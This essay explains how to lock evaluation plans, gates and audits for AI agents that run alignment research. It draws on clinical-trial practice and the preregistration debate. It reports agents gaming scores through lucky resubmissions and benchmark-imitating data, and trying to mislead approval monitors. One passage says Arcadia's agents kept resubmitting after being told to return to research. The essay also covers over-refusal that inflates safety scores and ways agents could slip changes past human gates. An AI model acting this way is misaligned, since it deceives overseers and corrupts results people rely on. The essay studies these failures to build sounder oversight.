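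The capability check was much less sensitive. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts. If the untrained model follows 70% of them, each model's interval extends about 6 points either way, so the intervals separate only when the drop reaches roughly 13 points. All ten reported methods reduced instruction-following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues state that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged. Detecting a 3-point drop this way would take about 3,600 prompts. Directly comparing the two models' answers to the same prompts would probably take fewer.

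### Papers written before the results

Before training, the agent had to write a short paper that explained why its method should work, cited at least five earlier works, and set out the training objective, data and settings. It contained no results. The software froze each paper under a permanent identifier before any score existed and later attached it unchanged to the score, so an agent could not invent a new rationale to fit the outcome.

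Two automatic monitors then examined the submission. One checked the code to confirm that the method used no benchmark data, no training data from the agent itself or another frontier model, and no data generated by a larger model. The other compared the paper with the code, and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Approval applied only to that exact code, so the agent needed new approval after any edit. The scoring program would not score unapproved code.

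Comparing the paper with the code can expose a contradiction that hash checks would miss. But the monitors are themselves language models, and some of the agents tried to get banned plans past them.

The papers resemble preregistrations but are incomplete. They specify no minimum effect or decision rule, so they cannot be used to determine whether a particular method succeeded or failed. They also cannot correct for the luck involved in picking the best of about 150 scored methods, but they record every method the agents proposed, including the unsuccessful ones, which provides the count needed for such a correction.

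### Results and cheating

The agents raised the score for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For every failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

After the runs, another monitor read the full records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat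 of a method that already worked well. The study reported none of the 39 as its best method.

The 2.4% includes only cheating that a monitor could recognise. Recognising it was fairly easy because the agents often stated their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, but that a more determined agent might. The figure also does not show how much the stricter environment helped, because Wen and colleagues did not publish a comparable rate.

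### Did the agents need human ideas?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for training methods to address seven of the failures. The ideas came from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each idea addressed one failure, and researchers had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

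The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. The headline numbers also make the difference look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and people closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. The two methods were also similar, since both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gave without it.

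A more informative experiment tested whether human ideas help agents. In 30 runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea. They had to implement it faithfully before changing it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In 30 other runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

Giving agents different human ideas did not help. Chen and colleagues ran 21 teams of agents on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering a harmful request. Seven teams had no human idea, seven gave all five agents the same idea, and seven gave each agent a different one. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. The teams with five different ideas began with a wider range of methods, but that range narrowed within about 20 attempts as the agents converged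 on one family of methods.

This result seems to conflict with the earlier study, where different starting points helped a lot, but those starting points were vague, while these were complete methods. The newer agents also began with a shared survey of the literature, so they may already have known most of what the researchers would suggest. Chen and colleagues point out that because both groups read human research, the experiment tests whether a person needs to choose the direction once the measure is fixed, not whether human ideas are useful at all.

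People seem to add more when the task is to build the measure. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent create benchmarks of ten tasks each, and looked for ones that were both valid and difficult. They then tested the benchmarks on Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the construction:

| Human input | Benchmark topic | Claude Opus 5's score (lower means harder) |
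|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 84.4 |

The evidence is thin. The first row comes from a single run on a topic the agent chose, and the detailed condition supplied source material as well as advice. Li and colleagues also expect models to need less human help as they improve. Still, both findings fit a division of labour in which people decide what to measure and agents look for ways to improve it.

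### What people locked and what they left open

The two environments locked different things:

| | Weak-to-strong study | Alignment failures study |
|---|---|---|
| Models and scoring | Locked | Locked |
| Training method | Free | Free, but frozen in a paper and approved before each run |
| Training data | Fixed examples with the teacher's labels | Free, except for benchmark data and the output of stronger models |
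| Order of work | Free | Write, get approval, train, submit |
| Submissions | Unlimited | One per cycle, for up to 48 hours |
| Side effects | No check | Capability check |
| Final test | Other tasks, and one trial on a large model | Held-out benchmark, audit and larger models |

Chen and colleagues prescribed an order of work, a practice Wen and colleagues had found harmful. The required steps mostly concerned recording and approving a method, and the agents remained free to decide what to try and why. No run omitted these steps, so nobody knows how much they hindered the agents. They clearly did not stop the search, since the agents made as many as 150 or more attempts for each failure.

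### A measure that is also a target

Fixing the measure in advance defines success before anyone has a result to defend. None of the agents could decide afterwards that a different benchmark was fairer, as the two agents in the honesty example did with their baselines and scoring. Because nobody had to interpret a report, the fixed measure also avoided the kind of slanted verdict that Alizadeh and colleagues obtained from Claude Code.

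Using a fixed benchmark still requires human judgement, but at an earlier stage, when people choose the benchmark. In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides" whether a fix works. In the later version, they wrote instead that evaluations chosen in advance decide, and they dropped "reliably" from the title. The later wording is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model replies for each. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors in human judgement could go unnoticed in research that has no such benchmark.

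An agent working towards a fixed benchmark can raise the score by changing the behaviour the benchmark samples or by fitting the benchmark's own features, such as its question format or typical kind of attack. Chen and colleagues showed the difference by letting one team improve the score on only one benchmark for prompt injection, the failure in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −12% on a third, where the training had made the model worse.

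When the experiment was repeated on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but no team's gains carried over, on average, to the others. Scoring on several benchmarks together reduces this problem because few tricks work on all of them.

A model can pass almost any test of harmful behaviour by refusing most requests. In one week-long run, 12 agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model to improve ten aspects of safety together. Chen and colleagues expected this shortcut, so they had added a check for excessive refusals in advance. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed got 21.6. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the check, an overcautious model would have ranked first on the locked measure,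 and the reported progress would have been more than twice as large.

In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes asking Claude agents to gather evidence for a blog post, which a language model scored. The agents soon found that the scores were noisy, so they stopped doing research and kept resubmitting nearly the same text in the hope of a higher score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The team asked the agents to return to research, but they gave priority to their original instruction to maximise the score.

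In another run, Arcadia's agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. The agents reached the maximum score at once, which made the measure useless. They then devised harder tests and found a method that worked, and the team considers this by far its most successful run. A second attempt went much the same way. The team attributes this to the agents having no score left to raise, which freed them to pursue the purpose of the task. Two runs of one task cannot establish that explanation, and a laboratory could hardly rely on agents to choose good tests for themselves. Still, these runs are a reason to tell agents what the measure is for.

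### What an untouched audit adds

Chen and colleagues held back one more test, which used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and another model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The scenarios are new, so a method cannot succeed by fitting the format of a benchmark.

The researchers took the leading methods on the hill-climbing score, chose the one that did best on the held-out benchmark, and then audited it. This order matters because choosing by the held-out benchmark made the chosen method's result on that benchmark slightly too favourable. The audit result did not have this bias, since it was not used to select anything. The chosen methods behaved better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

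An audit stays informative because few decisions depend on it. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that training a model against a detector of bad behaviour is doomed, but that using the detector only to check finished models is a good idea. A check that rejects a few candidates gives a method much less opportunity to adapt to it than thousands of training steps do. Like any held-out set, though, the check becomes less informative with repeated use.

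The audit also revealed how much the agents' later efforts had achieved. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking, with 100 conversations for each:

| Method's position on the hill-climbing score | Deception (lower is safer) | Prompt injection (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
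| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A mid-ranked method did about as well in the audit as the top-ranked one. The lowest-ranked deception method had slightly improved its hill-climbing score, yet it made the model behave worse than with no training. Perhaps the benchmarks gave no further useful guidance past the middle of the ranking, or perhaps such small models cannot become much safer. Chen and colleagues add that four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell whether the gains stop or only slow down.

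In another experiment, Chen and colleagues required the agents to propose more unusual methods for sycophancy. The winning method had a higher hill-climbing score than the original winner but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. A laboratory that relied only on the locked score would have chosen the wrong method.

The audit can also miss problems. Claude models acted as both auditor and judge, and a Claude model had designed the training methods, so they could all overlook the same problem. Each audit looked for the same kind of failure that the benchmarks measured, so it would probably miss a new kind that the training had introduced.

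In the most ambitious run, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But the agent had been trying to raise the Petri score throughout the run, so the comparison probably makes the agent's method look better than it is. The run had no audit that was kept out of the search, which a fair comparison would need.

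## How a locked plan is changed while the work is under way

Even a careful plan can be impossible to follow. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested whether long instructions written for a particular profession, such as bioinformatics, help a language model answer science questions. Kassis froze the questions and planned comparisons before the main runs but had to depart from the plan several times.

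The plan included runs at high reasoning effort, but the company serving the model rejected that setting, so Kassis requested the minimal setting instead. According to the logs, the model still produced reasoning text, so Kassis did not present these runs as a test without reasoning. The program that read the model's answers also contained bugs. The long instructions lowered the success rate on 60 bioinformatics problems by 9.4 percentage points with the original program and by 10.0 with the bugs fixed. Kassis reported both figures.

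Finally, the plan was to calculate error margins by resampling whole topics, which gives unstable results when a benchmark has few topics. For benchmarks with fewer than eight topics, Kassis resampled individual questions instead. This choice can change the verdict. On one medical benchmark, the margin excluded zero only when Kassis resampled whole topics.

### Deviations, amendments and new studies

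An amendment is a plan change that people approve and record before it takes effect. Suppose someone finds 20 wrong entries in the answer key of the sycophancy experiment. If a person approves a corrected key before any final copy answers the test questions, the correction is an amendment.

A deviation is a departure from the plan, such as the agent training two copies on too few examples. If nobody notices until after the copies are scored, the laboratory has to disclose the mistake and may also repeat the runs.

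Some changes require a new study. Suppose caving falls by 2.2 points, which the specification counts as inconclusive, and the laboratory then decides that a 2-point reduction would be useful. It cannot lower the minimum from 3 points to 2 and declare success, because the result prompted the change. It has to register a new plan and train new copies with new seeds. A change to the question, such as testing a different model, also requires a new study.

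An amendment can bias the results even if a person approved it. Someone who has seen the scores can approve a convenient change as easily as an agent can propose one, so the record should state who had seen which results when the amendment was made.

### How clinical trials amend a protocol

*The GUIDE-HF protocol*, for a trial in heart failure patients, defines an amendment as any change or formal clarification that may affect the conduct of the trial or the benefit and safety of its participants. A change of telephone number, for example, is not an amendment. The sponsor and the hospital's ethics committee must both approve an amendment in writing. Doctors may depart from the protocol immediately to protect a patient, but must report this to the committee within 72 hours.

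Other trials divide the work slightly differently. In an example from *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the sponsor first discusses important changes with the steering committee. The sponsor waits for the ethics committee's approval before making substantial changes, and reports minor ones once a year. It also informs the local investigators and the trial registry.

Blinding usually continues through an amendment, so the investigators cannot choose a change to suit results they have seen. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of a 12-month automated text message intervention* describes a trial of weight management after childbirth that raised its planned size from 850 to 888 women. The investigators expected new pregnancies to exclude more women than they had first assumed, and they could make that correction without knowing whether the text messages worked. The data monitoring committee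 does see the results, so if it suggested a new primary outcome, the suggestion could reveal something about them.

Amendments to trial protocols are very common. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 publicly funded British trials and found that 90 had changed their methods after ethical approval, with 846 changes in all. In industry, more than 75% of protocols need at least one substantial amendment, according to *Navigating Protocol Amendments* (Cole and Thurmond, 2026).

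Many of these changes were harmless. Mott and colleagues classed 348 of them as clarifications. Almost half of the changes with a known date came within a year of approval, when staff were probably finding out which instructions were unclear. But the trials also added outcomes 50 times, removed or reduced them 22 times, and cut the sample size 14 times.

Formal approval evidently does not guarantee a usable public record of changes. Only 24% of the changes came with a reason. The trials' registry entries showed only 33% of the changes to outcomes and 3% of the changes to the analysis.

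Psychologists usually don't need permission to depart from a preregistration. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* describes a check of 23 preregistered papers. All but two deviated from their plans, and only one fully disclosed its deviations.

### When a deviation makes a test stronger or weaker

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), the methodologist Daniel Lakens argues that researchers should not treat every deviation as a problem. Lakens judges a deviation partly by its effect on the severity of the test. A claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. A deviation can lower or raise severity, and it can also make the conclusion more valid. Lakens discusses five situations in which researchers may have to deviate:

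- an unforeseen event
- an error in the plan
- information missing from the plan
- a violated assumption that nobody had tested
- evidence against a supporting hypothesis on which the test relies

In the sycophancy experiment, a departure from the plan could make the test less severe or more severe. Suppose the method really reduces caving by only 1 point. With five copies per method, the laboratory would measure a reduction of 3 points or more about 2% of the time. If the laboratory sees a reduction of 2.7 points and lowers the minimum to 2.5, the test becomes less severe, because a method this weak would pass about 6% of the time. If the laboratory instead decides, before seeing any scores, to train ten copies per method and keep the 3-point minimum, the test becomes more severe, because the chance of passing falls to about 0.1%.

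Correcting a wrong answer key makes the score a more accurate measure of caving. But checking the key only after disappointing results creates the same bias as repeating only disappointing runs.

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, argues that a plan loses its main advantage if it allows deviations. A false-positive rate describes what would happen if researchers repeated the whole procedure many times. If they are willing to change the analysis whenever the data reveal a problem, nobody knows how often or in what way they would have changed it with other data, so the false-positive rate rises by an unknown amount. Rubin concludes that such a test is no more transparent than one without a preregistration.

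The objection applies to changes prompted by the data. Kassis's substitution was not one of these, because the company would have rejected the setting whatever the results. For other changes, a laboratory could partly answer the objection by resetting the agent, giving it resampled data and counting how often it asks for the same change, much as Gunsilius and colleagues did with the choice of analysis. The answer is only partial because the laboratory could not reset the person who approved the change.

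Rubin also points out that severity has more than one meaning. Lakens relies on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's version, which takes account of how researchers selected their hypotheses and evidence. Karl Popper's measure ignores this:

severity = P(evidence, given the hypothesis and background knowledge) / P(evidence, given background knowledge alone)

If a hypothesis makes a result 80% likely and background knowledge alone makes it 20% likely, the test's severity is 4 (80% divided by 20%). The severity is the same whether someone wrote the hypothesis before or after the experiment. Popper relied on other scientists to criticise a biased choice. Their criticism is a weak safeguard against an agent that can try hundreds of hypotheses in an afternoon and report only the best.

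### An AI-run project with four gates

*LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu et al., 2026) describes a project in which agents ran the experiments and people controlled changes to the plan. The project studied mixture-of-experts models, language models that divide most of their parameters among many small networks, called experts, and use only a few experts for each piece of text. Some recent designs also pass the text through the same layers twice. Earlier papers had reported that this looping improves predictions, but their looped models also differed from the ordinary ones in other ways, such as the number of layers.

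Tian and colleagues therefore built a control model that had the same shape and used nearly the same amount of compute, but had no repeated layers. The control did as well as the looped model, so the repetition added almost nothing. The project's public record covers 12 studies and 482 runs over 36 days, including 31 runs that failed or were cut short.

The researchers chose the questions, and they wrote or approved a specification for each study. It contained:

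- the models to compare and the only differences allowed between them
- the settings that every run had to share, with a reason for each
- the settings that could vary, with a rule for each
- the criteria for an answer
- a budget in GPU hours

Eleven of the 12 studies also registered predictions before they had results. Within these limits, agents wrote the code, reviewed each other's changes and ran the experiments. The reviewing agent worked in a fresh session, without the history of the session that produced the change.

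People kept four decisions, though they could delegate them:

| Gate | What people decide | What agents may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| New work | Whether to start a study, or change what an approved one compares, holds fixed or lets vary | Work within the approved specification |
| Merging | Whether a change becomes part of the shared code | Merge if people have delegated it, the latest version has passed review and no protected file changes |
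| Budget | Whether to launch runs that would exceed the budget | Launch runs within the budget, counting the hours used by failed runs |
| Conclusion | Whether the study is finished | Nothing, unless people delegate the decision |

The protected files included the configurations, the data, the evaluation code and the rules themselves.

An agent also had to halt whenever it could not stay within the specification, for example if it could reach a required setting only by changing the comparison. It then returned the question to the researchers with its evidence, at most three options and a recommendation. This format lets the researchers decide quickly without sorting through a long list of possibilities, but it also lets the agent choose which ones they see.

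### A checker that ignores the agent's report

Before each run received any computing time, the software created a record that fixed the exact version of the code, the settings, and hashes of the data and software environment. Nobody could change the run's settings afterwards. Failed runs stayed on record. Agents could repeat a run after a hardware or system failure, but never because its result looked wrong.

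A program called the checker compared these records with the specification. It never used an agent's account of what it had done. It looked for:

- differences between runs that the specification did not declare
- required settings that were wrong or missing from the record
- runs that matched none of the planned models, or more than one
- planned models that nobody had run

It examined all the runs of a study together. Two runs can each look reasonable and still differ in a way that spoils the comparison.

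The checker only reported problems, and the agents were responsible for acting on them. They had to check the settings before requesting GPUs, check again after the launch, and stop any run that broke a required setting. If the checker found an undeclared difference, they had to consult the researchers. If that difference could affect the results, they had to stop the runs first. These were written rules, and written rules alone failed in Meiklejohn's project. The harness could have stopped the offending runs itself.

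In one study, the researchers published the specification and four predictions at 10:28 on 3 November 2026. By 13:42, eight runs had started and the agents had checked them against the specification. All eight finished, using 315 of the 640 GPU hours in the budget, and the checker printed "no deviation". Eight more runs of the same size would also have fit within the budget, so the budget gate did little to limit this study.

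Tian and colleagues did not run a similar project without gates, so nobody can tell how many mistakes the gates prevented. The checker could not catch errors in how the researchers judged the results, and the project's most difficult change involved this kind of error.

### A noise estimate that turned out to be wrong

Tian and colleagues measured prediction error in thousandths of a bit per byte. To decide whether two models really differed, they needed to know how much this error varied between seeds. They registered a single standard deviation, 1.03, for models trained with either AdamW or Muon, two optimizers (algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training).

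With more repeated runs, the standard deviation was 1.31 for AdamW and 0.62 for Muon. If the two were equally noisy, a gap this wide would appear only about 1% of the time. The researchers counted a difference as real if it was at least two standard errors.

With three seeds for each model, the calculation from the sycophancy example turns the registered value of 1.03 into a threshold of 1.7 for both optimizers. The separate values give 2.1 for AdamW and 1.0 for Muon. Tian and colleagues used the separate values for their conclusions and printed the registered verdicts beside them. Of 18 comparisons, three changed:

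| Comparison | Difference | Registered rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped model against an ordinary model of the same depth, AdamW | 1.9 | Real (threshold 1.7) | Within noise (2.1) |
| Standard model with some layers repeated against a deeper model of equal cost, Muon | 1.1 | Within noise (1.7) | Real (1.0) |
| Benefit of residual scaling under AdamW against its benefit under Muon | 2.7 | Within noise (2.9) | Real (2.6) |

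Residual scaling, in the last row, reduces how much certain layers contribute to the model's calculations.

This was a deviation because the researchers changed the rule after they had results. Two of the three new verdicts suited their argument. The first removed an apparent advantage of the looped model, and the third supported their claim that the benefit of residual scaling depends on the optimizer. The second went against their argument, since it left looping with a small advantage that would not have counted under the registered rule. The main comparison, between the looped model and its control, was within noise under both rules.

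Replacing the rule was still right. The registered threshold should have given a false positive about 5% of the time. With the spreads the researchers later measured, two equally good models would differ by more than 1.7 about 12% of the time under AdamW and 0.1% of the time under Muon, so the old rule was too lenient for AdamW and far too strict for Muon. The new rule came from a general calculation, and the researchers applied it to every comparison, including the one where it weakened their case.

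The registered value combined two groups of AdamW runs with four groups of Muon runs. Calculated separately, the standard deviations were already about 1.56 for AdamW and 0.62 for Muon. If the plan had fixed the formula and required a separate estimate for each optimizer, updating the value would have been a planned adaptation rather than a deviation.

Readers can check the change because the paper prints the score for every seed in these groups, along with the old value, the new values and both sets of verdicts. They can recalculate the thresholds and see which conclusions depend on the choice. If Tian and colleagues had printed only the revised verdicts, nobody could have seen from the paper's tables that three had changed.

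### A prediction that held on one seed

The study that began on 3 November used different thresholds for its predictions. It counted a difference of 0.002 bits per byte between two models as meaningful, based on how much results varied between seeds in an older version of the code. The registered tests used only one seed.

Several predictions concerned residual scaling. Tian and colleagues had proved that it is equivalent to changing the learning rate, weight decay and initial values of certain parameters, so they also tested the learning-rate part and the initial-value part separately. Three of the predictions for AdamW had these results, with negative numbers meaning lower error:

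| Change to the standard model | Main prediction | One seed | Registered verdict | All available seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual scaling | Error falls by more than 2 | −4.0 | Held | −1.4 |
| Learning-rate part alone | Error falls by at least 2 | −2.9 | Held | −0.8 |
| Initial-value part alone | Error changes by no more than 2 | −2.3 | Failed | −0.3 |

All the figures in the last column are within noise. Residual scaling had three seeds in that column. Each separate part had only one, whose result was compared with the standard model's average over three seeds.

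The cause was largely a baseline that did badly by chance. On the first seed, the standard model's error was 2.0 above its three-seed average, so anything compared with it looked better than it was. This also made two predictions look right and a third look wrong.

The old threshold was too low. With a standard deviation of 1.31 and one seed per model, a change with no effect would appear to lower the error by more than 2 about 14% of the time. A correct threshold of two standard errors, which is 3.7 with one seed per model, would also have missed the problem, because the first result was −4.0. The problem became visible only after additional seeds were run.

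Tian and colleagues kept the registered verdicts, including the failure, and printed the later measurements beside them. The new data favoured the failed prediction, so they could have quietly relabelled it a success while leaving the successful predictions alone. Showing both sets of results prevents this. It also shows that a registered success can mean little when the plan specifies too few runs. Only nine of the project's models received extra seeds, so its other results still depend on a single seed.

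### What the gates cost

Every gate causes some delay. In the November study, a little over three hours passed between publishing the specification and having all eight runs under way. That time included technical work, so the approval itself may have taken much less. Each run then took about five hours on eight GPUs, so the delay was noticeable but tolerable. But an agent that stops on a Friday evening could easily wait until Monday.

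Changing a trial's plan costs much more. Mott and colleagues cite American estimates from 2016 that an average amendment costs $141,000 to $535,000 to implement. In 2021/22, Britain's 64 research ethics committees reviewed 2,674 new studies and 7,175 substantial amendments, or about 2.7 amendments for every new study.

Human attention is probably the scarcer resource for a laboratory with many agents. If people had approved each of the 482 runs, they would have made about 13 decisions a day for 36 days, plus any decisions about code changes. Anthropic found with its coding agent that users tend to stop paying attention to repeated requests. Tian and colleagues reduced the number of decisions by requiring approval for whole studies, and for computing only when a launch would exceed the budget. This works only if the specification clearly defines which changes are minor. Otherwise an agent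 can avoid the approval step by describing an important change as a clarification.

A person at a gate is also under pressure to approve. The hardware may be idle, the laboratory has already paid for part of the experiment, and the agent has supplied a recommendation that takes seconds to accept. A few rules could make refusal easier:

- One of the agent's options should always be to end the study and report it as incomplete.
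- The person should decide without seeing the scores, as trial investigators do, unless the request cannot be understood without them.
- The record should contain the person's own reason, since a copied recommendation gives no sign that anyone considered it.

A laboratory can also test its approval gates by occasionally submitting a change request with a serious flaw, such as a new baseline that favours the method, and checking whether the reviewer rejects it.

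## Room for exploration around a locked test

Approval gates work best when people already know what they want to test. Early in a project they often don't, and a plan written then can lock in the wrong question. Some critics of preregistration argue that it adds little even when the question is clear.

### The case against fixing a plan

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) argues that how much a statistical test can reveal about a theory depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the theory. Preregistration cannot improve a poor match. Suppose a researcher believes that a training method reduces sycophancy by making a model more confident in what it knows. The model caving less often would fit that theory, but it would also happen if the method had only made the model stubborn. The laboratory could lock every detail of this test and still not learn which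 explanation is right. Szollosi and colleagues also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories.

In slides answering the critics, Lakens (2025) cites a survey with 288 responses that identified better planning and transparency as the main benefits of preregistration, and time as the main barrier. This answers only part of the objection, because better planning is not the same as better theory. Lakens also complains that the critics contradict one another: Szollosi and colleagues treat statistical problems as irrelevant because theory dictates which comparisons to make, while others reject preregistration for the opposite reason. That disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since someone who knows the field has to check that the metric can separate a theory from its rivals, and locking the specification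 can't replace that check.

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, dispute the statistical argument for preregistration. A valid test can use the same data more than once, though defenders of preregistration often claim otherwise. The t-test, one of the most common tests in science, takes the sample size, the average and the standard deviation from the same data. It is valid because statisticians worked out how the result behaves when all three come from one sample.

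Researchers can even let the data choose the hypothesis if they correct for it. Suppose an agent compares two groups that do not differ, notices which has the higher average, and tests whether that group is higher. With a z-score threshold of 1.645, the usual one for a one-sided 5% test, it gets a false positive 10% of the time, because it would have tested the opposite direction if the other group had the higher average. A threshold of 1.96 restores the 5% rate. In simulations with a million repetitions, Devezer and colleagues found that a test of this kind kept the right error rate after correction, while tests locked in advance to assume a normal distribution did not when the data followed other distributions. Devezer and colleagues conclude that valid inference does not require preregistration and that a rigid plan can prevent valid inference. They accept that preregistration improves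 documentation and gives later reviewers a record relatively free from publication bias.

Their remedy requires knowing exactly how the data influenced the choice, which is easy when there were two possible directions but very hard after a week of improvised analysis. Christensen, Haugegaard and Jakobsen (2026), in *Why reporting requires more than findings*, point out that if researchers report only some of their analyses, nobody can determine how many tests they ran, and the risk of a false positive becomes "unquantifiable rather than merely inflated". The remedy is more practical with agents because the replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues can estimate how much the data influenced an agent's choice.

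In *preregistration criticisms*, Rubin distinguishes historical transparency, which shows what particular researchers predicted at a particular time, from contemporary transparency, which lets anyone examine the data in ways nobody planned. Rubin wants reformers to put more effort into the latter. This argument is persuasive when one dataset contains everything, but contemporary transparency cannot reveal AI experiments that a laboratory ran and never published.

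### Discoveries nobody planned

Researchers at OpenAI accidentally left some training runs going for days instead of hours. They found that small neural networks that had only memorised their training examples suddenly learned the underlying rule, an effect now called grokking. An ordinary stopping criterion would have ended the runs before this happened.

In *Prespecified analysis plans are not suitable for exploratory experimental physiology research*, Richter, Kiens and Mackey (2026) fear that journals will suppress discoveries of this kind by demanding fixed plans. They argue that basic physiology experiments mostly generate hypotheses, and that the purpose of studies measuring thousands of molecules at once is to choose outcomes after seeing the results. They also doubt the benefits of fixed plans, citing an estimate that in some fields at least a quarter of clinical trials may be problematic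 or even invented, despite compulsory registration.

Rasmussen, Bailey and Stewart (2026), in *Transparency as the foundation of discovery*, reply that researchers can still follow up a surprise, because a plan only records which decisions came before the data and which came after. Preregistration was also not designed to stop fraud. Researchers can keep their freedom by describing their findings as provisional, but they should fix the main choices first if they want to write that a study "demonstrates" something.

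The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Richter and colleagues would rather have researchers repeat a new finding within the same study, in another group of people or another experimental setup. That repeat already tests the finding on fresh data, and it becomes a confirmatory test if someone fixes the analysis beforehand.

In *The Case Against Registered Reports*, Gundersen considers which AI research suits registered reports. None of the 20 leading AI journals Gundersen checked offered them, though 18 encouraged authors to share code and data. The format doesn't suit theoretical work, which has no experiment to register, or exploratory work, which has no hypothesis. Review before an experiment also delays researchers who are racing to publish a new idea, and AI conferences usually have one review cycle with a single deadline. Gundersen could not build a case against registered reports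 for experiments that test a definite hypothesis and can wait for a journal. The delay matters less inside a laboratory, where a colleague could review an agent's plan the same day.

### Free search, then one locked test

The simplest way to keep both discovery and confirmation is to do them in turn:

1. Before the search, the harness sets aside test data that the agent cannot read, or the laboratory commits to producing new data afterwards.
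2. The agent explores the development data however it likes. The harness logs every run, but no result from this stage counts as a test.
3. The agent proposes one claim and gives the best reasons to doubt it.
4. People approve a specification for testing that claim, and the harness locks it.
5. The harness runs the test once, on the fresh data and with new seeds.
6. The report gives the verdict and labels everything from the search as exploratory.

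The search needs no statistical correction because the fresh data played no part in it. The agent can also follow up early failures, which matters because Wen and colleagues' agents did worse with a prescribed workflow than without one. The agent can report anything unexpected that turns up in step 5 and take it back to step 2.

The search will usually overstate the effect, because it selects for lucky results. If it suggests a 6-point fall in caving but 3 points would be worth having, the locked test should have enough seeds to detect a 3-point fall.

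### Splitting data that already exist

When nobody can produce fresh data, as with a finished survey, the harness can split the existing data at random and give the agent only one part to explore. It has to make the split once, before the search, because an agent that could redraw it could pick a favourable one.

The cost is statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose a single test on all the data would have 80% power at the 5% level. If the laboratory reserves a share f for the locked test, the power becomes:

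power = Φ(2.80 × √f − 1.96)

Here 2.80 is the size of the real effect in standard errors when the test uses all the data, and Φ again gives the probability of falling below a value.

| Share reserved for the test | Power |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 50% | 51% |

Splitting the data evenly between exploration and the locked test cuts the test's power from 80% to just over 50%, and restoring 80% power would take twice as much data.

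Splitting the data can also be worse than testing everything and correcting for the number of tests. Suppose an agent has 20 variations of a method, exactly one of them works, and the measurements are independent. If the agent chooses the best one on half of the data, it picks the right one about 55% of the time. When it does, the other half confirms the result 51% of the time, for an overall success rate of 28%. Testing all 20 on all the data with a Bonferroni correction would find the working variation 41% of the time. Splitting makes more sense when nobody can list beforehand what the agent will try, because then nobody knows how large a correction to make.

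### Plans with branches

A plan can also name several possible courses of action and the condition for each. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, recommend this for decisions that depend on features of the data, such as whether they follow a normal distribution. The sycophancy specification could contain these branches:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| The caving rate on the validation questions varies between copies with a standard deviation above 2.3 points | Train seeds 6 to 10 for each method before opening the test |
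| Exclusions leave fewer than 500 test questions | Add 500 reserve questions |
| Two learning rates come within half a point of each other on the validation questions | Use the lower rate |

With a standard deviation of 2.3, the extra copies would reduce the margin of error from 2.9 points to 2.1. None of these conditions depends on which method is ahead, so the agent can do little to steer the result through them. They also save people from answering the same questions at a gate.

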